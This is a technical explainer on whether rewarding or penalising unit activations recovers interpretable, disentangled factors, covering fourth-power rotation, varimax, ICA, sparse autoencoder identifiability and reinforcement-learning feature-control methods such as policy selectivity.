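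The test format also matters, because if the new pictures come from the two extremes too, participants can do well without knowing anything about moderate activations.

### The case against monosemantic units

Some researchers think monosemantic units are a handicap. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) starts from evidence that such units are rarer in larger language models, which also perform better. It proposes that monosemanticity may be negatively related to performance at large scale, and that engineers should speed up its decline. Simple ways of inhibiting monosemantic units have drawbacks, so the paper introduces Reverse Deactivation, which suppresses these units during training and raises the share of polysemantic ones.

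The starting observation only weakly supports the proposal. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, and if they learn more features for each unit, superposition alone would make monosemantic units rarer. Polysemanticity would then be a side effect of learning more features, and adding it to a network of fixed size would not necessarily help. Even if suppressing the most specialised units does improve performance, polysemanticity may not be the cause. Suppression might work like dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training and can improve performance by preventing a network from relying too heavily on any one unit.

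Other evidence conflicts with this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, contrasts a study by Wang and colleagues, in which less monosemanticity improved performance, with one by Yan and colleagues, which found that monosemanticity and model capacity rise together. The review considers the question unsettled.

The toy networks suggest that both sides could be right under different conditions. Monosemantic solutions were slightly better when there were more units than features, and slightly worse when the number of units was between 50% and 100% of the number of features. Large language models probably have far more features than units in any one layer. If so, an objective that forces their units to be monosemantic may well make them drop features they need.

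## What maximising activations recovers in theory

Researchers can prove what an activation reward recovers if the layer is simple enough. Most of the proofs concern linear layers, which have no ReLU. Even in a linear layer, the same reward can give each factor its own unit on one dataset and mix the factors thoroughly on another.

### Squared activations follow variance

Take a single linear unit with weights $w$, and subtract from each input its average value. The unit's average activation is then zero whatever the weights are, so we reward the average square instead. To rule out scaling, we fix the length of the weight vector at 1. The reward is

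$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] = w^T C w,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how much each pair of inputs varies together. The best $w$ is the direction along which the data vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component.

A unit can find this direction from one input at a time. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, showed this for a rule now known as Oja's rule:

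$$\Delta w = \eta \, a \, (x - a w).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The term $ax$ follows the gradient of the squared activation, and the term $-a^2 w$ shrinks the weights just enough to keep their length near 1.

Suppose the camera's two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because the whole scene tends to get lighter or darker at once. A unit that copies the left pixel has a reward of 1. A unit with weights (0.71, 0.71) has a reward of 1.8, the maximum, so maximising the reward produces a unit that measures overall brightness and mixes both factors equally. If the pixels were independent and the left one varied more, the same reward would produce a unit that responds only to the left pixel. In both cases the unit captures the direction of greatest variance, and whether that isolates a factor depends on the data.

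Möller (2020) explains that maximising the summed variance of several perpendicular units finds only the subspace spanned by the leading principal components, not the individual axes within it. With two units and two pixels, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 if each unit copies a pixel and 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 if the units align with the principal components. Counting one unit's variance twice breaks the tie in favour of the principal components, since 2 × 1.8 + 0.2 = 3.8 is more than 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. However, the principal components in this example mix the two pixels.

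Whitening the data removes the differences in variance by recombining the inputs so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and there are as many inputs as factors, whitening undoes the mixing except for a rotation (and possibly a reflection), so the angle still has to be found.

Squared activations can't help with this. If there are as many perpendicular units as input dimensions, their squared activations sum to the squared length of the input vector, which rotation doesn't change. The reward is therefore the same for every rotation, on every input.

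### Why fourth powers can find the angle

Fourth powers do change under rotation. Let two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each be nonzero with probability $t$, and let the nonzero values follow a standard normal distribution. Two perpendicular units turned by an angle $\varphi$ from the sources have activations

$$z_1 = s_1 \cos\varphi + s_2 \sin\varphi, \qquad z_2 = s_2 \cos\varphi - s_1 \sin\varphi.$$

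The square of a standard normal variable averages 1 and its fourth power averages 3, so $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = t$ and $\mathbb{E}[s^4] = 3t$. The expected sum of squares is $2t$ at every angle. In the sum of fourth powers, terms with odd powers average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1^4 + z_2^4] = 6t(\cos^4\varphi + \sin^4\varphi) + 12t^2\cos^2\varphi \sin^2\varphi = 6t - 3t(1-t)\sin^2 2\varphi.$$

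| Expected reward, summed over both units | Aligned (0°) | 22.5° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, $t = 0.1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fourth powers, $t = 0.1$ | 0.6 | 0.465 | 0.33 |
| Fourth powers, $t = 0.5$ | 3 | 2.625 | 2.25 |
| Fourth powers, $t = 1$ | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The difference depends on whether the sources appear alone or together. If only one source is present, at strength 1, the total reward is 1 for aligned units and 0.5 for units at 45 degrees, which contribute 0.25 each. If both sources are present at strength 1, the total is 2 for aligned units and 4 for units at 45 degrees, all of it from one unit with an activation of 1.41. Mixing therefore lowers the reward when a source appears alone and raises it when the two appear together. At $t = 0.1$, 18% of inputs contain exactly one source and only 1% contain both, so aligned units have a much higher average reward. At $t = 1$, both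 sources are always present and normally distributed, and the gains and losses from mixing cancel exactly.

### Recovering a whole layer of factors

*Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ4-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this works for any number of sources. It assumes that each input is $y = Dx$, where $x$ holds $n$ sources of the kind just described and $D$ is an unknown orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). The weights $A$ of $n$ linear units must also form an orthogonal matrix, and the reward is the sum of the fourth powers of all activations over all inputs.

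The theorem states that, with enough inputs, any weights that maximise the reward are very probably close to the true answer, except that the units may come in any order and with either sign. The order and signs can't be determined because changing them doesn't affect the reward, but this doesn't make the units harder to name.

The proof begins with the expected reward for one input,

$$3t\,\big[(1-t)\,g + t n\big],$$

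where $g$ is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of $AD$. Each row of $AD$ shows how strongly one unit responds to each source, and the squares in a row add up to 1. The fourth powers in the row therefore add up to at most 1, and reach 1 only if the whole response falls on a single source. So $g$ is at most $n$, and equals $n$ only when every unit responds to one source.

The rest of the proof shows that the reward on real samples stays close to this average if the number of inputs grows roughly as $n^2 \log n$. The guarantee weakens as $t$ approaches 1, where the sources become Gaussian, and as $t$ approaches 0, where most inputs are nearly empty.

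To find the best weights, Zhai and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Match: apply the current weights to every input to get the activations.
2. Stretch: cube each activation, so that 2 becomes 8 and 0.5 becomes 0.125. Multiply the cubes by the inputs and add up the results to get new weights.
3. Project: replace the new weights with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

If the columns of $Y$ are the inputs, each round replaces $A$ with the projection of $(AY)^{\circ 3} Y^T$ onto the allowed weights, where $\circ 3$ means cubing every entry. This is projected gradient ascent with an infinitely large step.

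For two units, and ignoring sampling, one round changes the angle $\varphi$ between units and sources according to $\tan\varphi' = \tan^3\varphi$. An angle of 30 degrees falls to 10.9 degrees after one round, then to 0.4, then to 0.00002. An angle above 45 degrees goes to 90, which is also correct, with the units swapped. An angle of exactly 45 degrees does not change, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards 0 or 90.

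Zhai and colleagues proved that the method reaches a correct answer from any other starting point in this two-unit case, but for larger layers their proof covers only starting points already close to a correct answer. In their experiments, though, the method found the sources in all 100 random trials with 50 sources, 20,000 inputs and $t = 0.3$, taking fewer than 30 rounds each time. It did equally well with 100 sources and 40,000 inputs. Higher powers converge in fewer rounds if sampling error is ignored, but they need far more data because a few extreme activations dominate the sum.

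A reward for large activations can recover the true factors if it uses the right power and the weights are orthogonal. But the theorem also assumes that the units are linear, that the factors are independent and often absent, and that there are exactly as many units as factors, which is not true under superposition.

### Heavy tails, independent components and varimax

Statisticians had used fourth powers for decades before this result. Independent component analysis, or ICA, tries to recover independent factors from a linear mixture. One standard version searches for directions in which the kurtosis is extreme. For a quantity with mean zero, kurtosis is

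$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2}.$$

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a distribution with heavier tails, in which values far from the average are more common. The sources in the example above have a kurtosis of $3/t$, or 30 at $t = 0.1$. Zhai and colleagues point out that for such sources, with weights of length 1, the ICA objective is the same as maximising the fourth power. But the older algorithms usually recover one factor at a time, while theirs finds the whole layer at once.

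Kurtosis also shows what happens with other kinds of factor. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, give the expected sum of fourth powers for $k$ independent factors with variance 1:

$$3k + (\kappa - 3)\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^4.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the response of unit $i$ to factor $j$, and the sum reaches its maximum of $k$ when each unit responds to one factor. Separating the factors maximises the reward if $\kappa$ is above 3 and minimises it if $\kappa$ is below 3.

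The camera with dark and lit pixels is an example of the latter. If the pixels are independent, dark and lit equally often, and rescaled to −1 and 1, their kurtosis is 1. The reward is then 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 for units that copy the pixels and 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 for units at 45 degrees. The fourth-power reward therefore selects the rotated code that scored 0 on DCI disentanglement. Recovering the pixels would require penalising fourth powers instead. ICA can handle both cases because it looks for both low and high extremes of kurtosis.

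Psychologists developed a similar method. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) describes how researchers compress many measurements into a few principal components, then rotate these to make them easier to interpret. The most popular rotation is Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. For principal components, it amounts to maximising the sum of fourth powers. For students' exam answers, it might turn two hard-to-interpret components into one for linguistic ability and one for mathematical ability.

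Critics objected for decades that every rotation fits the data equally well, so no particular rotation is meaningful. Rohe and Zeng reply that the objection holds only for normally distributed factors. By Maxwell's theorem, independent factors have the same joint distribution after every rotation only if they are normal. Varimax needs heavy-tailed factors, and a factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time always has heavy enough tails. This gives a statistical reason for the old advice to check that most entries in a rotated component are near zero.

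Rohe and Zeng also applied varimax to 300,000 *New York Times* articles and a vocabulary of 102,660 words. When they plotted one principal component against another, the articles formed streaks that ran out from the centre at an angle to the axes. Varimax lined the streaks up with the axes, so most articles scored near zero on most components. Heavy-tailed topics would produce this pattern, but a sparse component could still combine several subjects.

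Varimax also needs a lot of data. Han and Zhang proved that the number of samples must grow at least as the square of the number of factors, and that this is nearly enough if the kurtosis stays clearly above 3. With fewer samples, a rotation that aligns units with individual examples can get so much reward from those few examples that it scores higher than the correct rotation. For a layer of 4,096 units, the square is about 17 million. An activation reward on a wide layer may therefore produce units that fire strongly for particular training examples but correspond to no factor.

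### When the mixing is not linear

Real images are not linear mixtures of their factors, and without linearity the guarantees collapse. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that

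- the scrambled factors have exactly the same distribution as the originals,
- the scrambling is reversible, and
- almost everywhere, each scrambled factor depends on every original one.

For example, let two pixel brightnesses be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. Brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0, then 0.91 and −0.91, and finally 0.82 and 0.18. The two new numbers are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both pixels.

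Suppose two programs draw pictures. One uses the original brightnesses, while the other receives the scrambled ones and unscrambles them before drawing. Both programs produce each picture with the same probability. An unsupervised method receives only the pictures, so it can't determine whether the original or the scrambled brightnesses generated them, and any representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. The same limit applies to an activation reward computed only from the pictures.

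The theorem doesn't apply to a linear layer, because a linear layer can't do this kind of scrambling. The theorem rules out success for arbitrary data and arbitrary models, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure a suitable method can exploit. They tested six existing methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, on seven datasets with known factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, and scored each model on six disentanglement metrics.

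The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one, so a new activation reward needs to be tested with many seeds before a higher score is good evidence that it helps.

They also could not find a reliable way to pick good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar unsupervised scores were little help. They tried choosing settings that had worked elsewhere and counted how often these did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

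| Where the chosen settings had worked | Did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same metric, another seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, another metric | 62.6% |
| Another dataset, same metric | 59.3% |
| Another dataset, another metric | 54.9% |

The autoencoders in the experiment add noise to their activations during training. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy activations less dependent on each other, as intended, but the noise-free activations, which researchers usually take as the representation, tended to become more dependent. Only a method that directly penalised dependence between the noise-free activations avoided this.

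All the ways around the theorem add assumptions or information. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) mentions two from earlier work. Khemakhem and colleagues let the distribution of the factors depend on another observed variable, such as a class label. Horan and colleagues assume that the factors are not Gaussian and that small changes in the factors cause changes of matching size in the data. The scrambling above violates the second condition because it stretches some regions and squeezes others. Locatello and colleagues suggest using pairs of images known to share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or an agent that can interact with its surroundings.

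### More factors than units

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant for superposition, which fourth-power learning leaves out. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when an SAE has only one solution. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and latents, apart from order and sign. This is a weaker condition than finding the true features, but if two runs differ in more than order and sign, at least one must be wrong.

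Even knowing all the directions does not determine which latents an input activates. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each input may use two of them. The point (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first direction plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this ambiguity for any encoder that uses the whole dictionary, so two SAEs with identical directions can activate different latents on the same input.

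They also prove a positive result. The two runs must nearly agree if

- the reconstruction is accurate,
- the directions that the SAE uses for any two inputs are close to perpendicular when taken together,
- the features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and
- their strengths vary enough within each combination.

The first two conditions constrain the SAE and the last two concern the data.

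Nelson and colleagues then took a standard SAE, which keeps the 40 largest of its 4,096 latents for each input, and changed it step by step. They allowed negative latents, added a penalty on overlapping directions, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. The table shows how far two runs agreed on which latents were active, measured as intersection over union. The synthetic data consist of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

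| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative latents | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data, the full version is almost perfectly consistent. On both real models, it has the lowest reconstruction error but is less consistent than the standard SAE, although the strengths of its latents matched better on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to the optimisation, but real activations may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions on features. Either way, the theory doesn't yet guarantee that an SAE trained on a language model will find the same features each time it is trained.

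### Penalising activity can also separate factors

So far, separating the factors has usually meant rewarding activity. Whittington and colleagues proved that penalising activity can also separate them, if activations cannot be negative. Their idea comes from the brain, where a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and every spike uses energy.

Suppose two independent factors each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A linear unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 can reach −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay non-negative. A unit that responds to one factor with weight 1 varies just as much but needs a bias of only 1. The average squared activation is the variance plus the square of the bias:

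$$\text{mixed: } \tfrac{1}{3} + 1.4^2 = 2.29, \qquad \text{separate: } \tfrac{1}{3} + 1^2 = 1.33.$$

A unit that mixes two factors always needs a larger bias here, because both factors sometimes reach their worst values at the same time. If the layer's total variance is fixed, which prevents the layer from becoming inactive, each unit in the optimal linear representation encodes at most one factor. Several units may still encode the same factor, so the result guarantees modularity but not compactness.

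Another theorem covers units that receive only a linear mixture of the factors and must reconstruct it. It requires the factors' directions in the data to be perpendicular and equally long, and it fixes the overall size of the readout weights. If that size were not fixed, the layer could shrink its activations towards zero and enlarge the readout weights to compensate, which is the opposite of the scaling problem with activation rewards.

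Whittington and colleagues show in a correction to the published paper that the theorem fails for ReLU units. Two ReLU units can split a quantity between them without biases, one firing when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Four units can split the two 45-degree mixtures of the factors in this way. Every unit then depends on both factors, but the average energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear representation.

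Splitting the original factors would also give a penalty of 2/3, because each pair's squared activations add up to the square of the quantity it encodes. Rotation then doesn't change the penalty, just as it didn't change the squared reward on whitened data. Whittington and colleagues found that non-negativity and low energy separated factors in deeper ReLU networks and improved MIG scores on a standard image dataset. But the theorem doesn't explain those results, so the evidence for nonlinear networks is only experimental.

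Independence turns out to matter less than one might expect. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition under which the best linear, non-negative, low-energy autoencoder separates its factors. For two uncorrelated factors whose ranges are centred on zero, a mixed unit is cheaper than two separate ones if

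$$b_{\text{mixed}}^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2,$$

where each $b$ is the smallest bias that keeps the unit non-negative. Take weights of 1 and factors that range from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, and since 4 is more than 2, separate units win. If the two never get that low together, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed bias is only 1.2. Its square is 1.44, so mixing wins.

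Roughly, the factors separate if their possible combinations fill a rectangle, including its corners. They can be correlated as long as the extreme combinations sometimes occur. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one data point switched the best representation from separate to mixed. They also trained ReLU networks to report the position of a single lit pixel as two numbers, the region it was in and its place within that region. Removing corner combinations mixed the units far more than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

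This condition suits real data better than independence does, but it depends heavily on rare extreme values. The training samples may not include the combination of extremes needed to separate two factors.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the exact condition to factors combined by any linear mixture, so their directions need not be perpendicular. If two factors' directions overlap in the data, the penalty on weights pushes their encodings to overlap too. This can mix factors that would otherwise separate, and occasionally does the reverse. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) applies the same theory to the brain, where it may explain why grid cells, which track an animal's location, only sometimes shift their pattern towards rewards.

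### Rewards and penalties on the same data

The two approaches can be compared directly on two tiny datasets. In the first, each of two factors is independently −1 or 1, so the four points are the corners of a square. In the second, one factor is −1 or 1 while the other is 0, so the four points form a diamond. All four points are equally likely in both datasets.

| Data | Rewarding fourth powers (orthogonal linear units) | Penalising squares (non-negative linear units) |
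|---|---|---|
| Square | Mixes the factors | Separates the factors |
| Diamond | Separates the factors | Mixes the factors |

The diamond is a smaller square turned by 45 degrees. A method that relies only on the shape of the data will treat the two alike, so if it finds the factors in one, it will mix them in the other. Someone therefore has to know or guess whether the factors tend to appear alone or vary freely together. That knowledge and the constraints on the layer matter more than whether the objective rewards or penalises activity.

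## Agents rewarded for activating their own units

An activation reward can also affect an agent's behaviour, because the agent can raise an activation by changing what it sees rather than by changing a layer's weights on fixed data.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

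### Feature control

Jaderberg and colleagues turned each unit of a hidden layer into a reward of its own. For every unit $c$, the agent learns a separate policy $\pi_c$ that tries to activate that unit as much as possible. These policies share most of their layers with the main policy $\pi$, which pursues the real reward. The combined objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda \sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[R^{(c)}\big],$$

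where $\theta$ contains all the weights, $R$ is the discounted total of the real reward, and $R^{(c)}$ is the discounted total of unit $c$'s activation.

Learning to control many things is meant to teach the shared layers how the world responds to actions. Jaderberg and colleagues give the example of a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby must learn to pull red objects closer, move towards them, or cry until a parent brings one, and these skills also help with other goals.

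The extra policies learn by Q-learning. For each unit, the network estimates $Q_c(s, a)$, the total activation to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does whatever activates the unit most. Training compares this estimate with a target, $y$, and reduces the average squared error, $L_c$:

$$y = G_c + \gamma^n \max_b \hat{Q}_c(s_n, b), \qquad L_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q_c(s, a))^2\big].$$

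Here $G_c$ is the unit's discounted activation over the next $n$ steps, $s_n$ is the state the agent has reached by then, $b$ is any action it could take there, and $\hat{Q}_c$ is the estimate from an older copy of the weights. For example, suppose the robot with the two-pixel camera turns left, and ignore discounting. If unit C's activation adds up to 6 over the next few steps and the network's highest estimate for everything after that is 10, the total is 16. If the network had estimated 13 for turning left, training moves that estimate towards 16.

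Updating the estimate changes the weights of every layer that contributes to it, including the shared ones. Feature control therefore shapes the representation indirectly, by training the shared layers to carry information that predicts the units' future activations. The robot doesn't have to drive to the lamps, because Q-learning can improve one policy with experience collected by another. The main policy does all the driving, and the others learn from a record of the last 2,000 steps.

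As written, the combined objective also rewards the network for doubling its activations, because $\theta$ includes the weights that compute them. Q-learning doesn't train the network to do this, because it treats each reward as a fixed number and only reduces prediction errors, which larger activations tend to increase. Nothing in the loss favours units with a single meaning, so a unit that responds to both lamps and mirrors is as good a target as one that responds only to lamps.

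The paper's experimental evidence for feature control is limited. Jaderberg and colleagues applied it to the second hidden layer of their agent's image network, which has 32 feature maps of 9 by 9 positions, or 2,592 units. They report results they call preliminary for one level of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze game. Feature control improved on the baseline, the same agent without auxiliary tasks. After retuning each method, they plotted only its five best settings, so the result doesn't show how reliably feature control helps.

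The paper's final agent, UNREAL, uses pixel control instead of feature control, rewarding policies for changing small patches of the screen. It also has two auxiliary tasks related to the main reward. UNREAL averaged 87% of a human expert's score on 13 Labyrinth levels, compared with 54% for the baseline, and needed about a tenth as many steps to match the baseline's best performance. These scores are not evidence for rewarding hidden units. The paper reports no measure of interpretability or disentanglement, so it leaves open whether feature control made any unit easier to name.

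### A moving target

If the reward is a hidden unit's activation, the reward changes whenever the weights do. Unit C might drift during training until it responds to doorways instead of lamps, and then everything its policy has learned about finding lamps is useless. Even if only the scale of the activation changes, all the value estimates become wrong. Pixel control doesn't have this problem, because its rewards come from fixed patches of the screen.

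Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ran into instability when they used hidden features as subgoals. Every 100 steps, a controller in their agent picks one of the 32 feature maps in the second layer. A lower-level policy then earns a reward for changing that map's average activation, $m_k$, in proportion to

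$$\frac{|\Delta m_k|}{\sum_j |\Delta m_j|}.$$

The feature reward is given for changes in activation, up or down, rather than for high activation. The lower-level policy also receives the game's reward. Of the five mixtures tested, a weight of 0.75 on the game reward and 0.25 on the feature reward worked best.

During training, the agent's performance sometimes collapsed. Dilokthanakul and colleagues lengthened the stretch of play used for each update from 20 steps to 100 so that the features would change less often. Scores rose sharply in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge but fell to the baseline's level in another game, Frostbite. Longer stretches also let the network learn from events further back, so the changes in score can't be attributed to steadier features alone.

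In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the agent reached about the same best score as FuN, an earlier hierarchical agent, after fewer than a fifth as many observations. This comparison is rough because the two were tested in slightly different versions of the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Zaxxon, the agent's best scores were lower than FuN's.

An update to the paper changed its conclusion. An ordinary agent with no controller did just as well in Montezuma's Revenge when it received the same mixture of rewards. Dilokthanakul and colleagues now credit the gain mainly to useful features learned from the extra reward, and think the choice of subgoals contributed little.

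Dilokthanakul and colleagues also tried to see what the features meant by overlaying a chosen map's activations on the screen. One map was active along the path to a key, and another became active only when the character collected a sword. The examples are suggestive, but they found feature maps much harder to interpret than patches of pixels and did not score the maps.

Another solution is to learn the features first and keep them fixed. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) began with an existing method for disentangling images. They then divided each of $k$ features into $m$ ranges of values and trained one policy to reach each range. They prove that these $km$ policies can be recombined to achieve at least $(m+1)^k$ goals, provided the order of actions doesn't matter. With three features and five ranges per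 feature, 15 policies can achieve at least 216 goals. The policies benefit from the disentangled features but don't help produce them.

### Policy selectivity

The idea of dividing by the total change comes from Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*. They start from the assumption that an agent can change some factors of variation one at a time, such as the position of an object it can push. An autoencoder turns each state $s$ into latents $f_1(s), f_2(s), \dots$, and each latent has its own policy $\pi_k$, which should change that latent and no other. Policy selectivity measures how well an action $a$ does this:

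$$\mathrm{sel}(s, a, k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{|f_k(s') - f_k(s)|}{\sum_j |f_j(s') - f_j(s)|}\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The score is 1 if only latent $k$ changes, and $1/n$ if $n$ latents change equally.

Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s - g(f(s))\rVert^2\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \log \mathrm{sel}(s, a, k)\Big].$$

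The first term is the reconstruction error, with $g$ as the decoder. The second rewards selectivity, training the policies to choose selective actions and the encoder to make those actions change only one latent. In feature control, by contrast, the encoder is not trained to separate anything.

To see why the division matters, suppose the camera's left pixel has brightness 2 and its right pixel has brightness 1. The agent then turns up a lamp, which raises the left pixel's brightness to 3. The table compares two codes, each at its original scale and with all activations doubled.

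| Code | Activations before | Activations after | First unit's activation | First unit's selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: L, R | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mixed: L + R/2, R + L/2 | 2.5, 2 | 3.5, 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Separate, doubled | 4, 2 | 6, 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Mixed, doubled | 5, 4 | 7, 5 | 7 | 0.67 |

If the encoder could adapt to a reward for activation alone, it would learn the mixed code at the largest possible scale. Selectivity does not depend on scale and is higher for the separate code.

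The two rewards can also lead the agent to different actions. Suppose it can turn up either the left lamp alone or both lamps, by 1 each. With the mixed code, turning up both raises the first unit by 1.5 instead of 1, so a bare activation reward is higher for that action. But both units then change by 1.5, so selectivity is 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the left lamp alone. With the separate code, the bare reward is the same for either action, while selectivity is 1 for the left lamp alone and 0.5 for both lamps.

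Selectivity rewards a decrease in a latent as much as an increase. Bengio and colleagues also describe a directed version, which removes the absolute value from the numerator so that a policy has to raise its latent to be rewarded. This makes it a true activation reward, though it also penalises changes to other latents. The directed version is useful when the actions that raise a feature differ from those that lower it.

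The reconstruction term trains the latents to represent the scene. Without it, the encoder could leave out anything that was hard to control separately. Reconstruction alone doesn't separate factors, because the decoder can undo any reversible mixing of them.

### Experiments on small worlds

Bengio and colleagues first used a small square that could move up, down, left or right on a grid of pixels. An autoencoder with four latents and directed selectivity learned two latents that tracked the square's vertical position and two that tracked its horizontal position, with opposite signs in each pair. A plain autoencoder reconstructed the square just as well, but its latents did not correspond to the square's vertical and horizontal positions.

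This representation is modular but not compact, and its selectivity can't be perfect. If a step up raises one latent by as much as it lowers its partner, the rising latent scores only 0.5. Policy selectivity therefore penalises latents that mix factors and pairs of latents that encode the same factor, even though directed policies for opposite movements encourage such pairs.

A harder version had eight actions, including two identical ones for moving down, one for moving diagonally, and two for changing the square's colour. In the paper's example, each latent reacted to one action, and the policy for moving down could use either of the identical actions.

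*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) tested whether the reconstruction term is necessary. The agent could move two handwritten digits separately, one always odd and the other always even. When trained on selectivity alone, the network still learned latents that tracked the digits' four coordinates almost linearly, though more slowly than with reconstruction. So selectivity can be enough when the agent controls everything that varies.

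The same paper replaces the numbered list of latents with learned vectors, each describing a change and paired with a policy for causing it. This helps when there are too many objects to list in advance. In MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, the method separated an agent's horizontal and vertical movement. It treated two identical "up" actions as one change and did not create a separate change for diagonal movement.

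In *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018), Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues extended the learned vectors to policies lasting three steps. They also showed that a general form of selectivity is a lower bound on the mutual information between the chosen vector and the resulting representation. Raising this bound makes it easier to tell from the outcome which policy the agent followed. But training was unstable, and the network often learned only some of the possible changes. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the independence requirement is too strict.

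These studies support their claims mainly with regression slopes and plots from very simple worlds. None of them reports a standard score such as DCI, so we can't compare their representations directly with those of other methods.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) measured the separation more carefully in *From Pixels to Factors*. They note that Thomas and colleagues had only limited success matching a learned two-dimensional grid to the true one. Their own method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares what happens after an action with what happens when the agent waits.

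Suppose two lamps sometimes flicker by themselves, and a switch affects only the left one. If $L'$ and $R'$ are the next brightnesses, the right lamp's probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{P(L', R' \mid \text{press left})}{P(L', R' \mid \text{wait})} = \frac{P(L' \mid \text{press left})\,P(R' \mid \text{wait})}{P(L' \mid \text{wait})\,P(R' \mid \text{wait})} = \frac{P(L' \mid \text{press left})}{P(L' \mid \text{wait})}.$$

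ACF learns these ratios by training classifiers to distinguish the effects of different actions, with each latent contributing separately. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each latent will match one factor, up to order and a reversible rescaling, if every factor responds to some action and every learned ratio depends on at most one latent. They conjecture, but don't prove, that training will find ratios this simple. Unlike policy selectivity, ACF doesn't need to learn a policy for each factor and can use recorded actions.

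To score the result, they trained a small network to predict each true factor from each latent alone, and recorded the share of variation explained, $R^2$. They then matched latents to factors. In DoorKey, a game in which the agent must find a key and open a door, the average $R^2$ was 0.57 for matched pairs. The average for each latent's best prediction of any other factor was 0.25. Perfect separation of independent factors would give 1 and 0. ACF did better overall than the other methods they tested, but its latents were still far from perfectly separated.

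The comparison with waiting may not contribute much to the result. Without that part of the objective, the two scores were 0.51 and 0.24. Across five runs, the standard deviation for matched pairs was 0.04 with the comparison and 0.08 without it, so the difference it made could be partly chance.

### Factors the agent cannot control

All these methods rely on the agent being able to change a factor. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its method can't represent other agents or things that move by themselves. In DoorKey, the agent has to find the door to open it, but the door doesn't move during a game, and ACF failed to identify its vertical coordinate.

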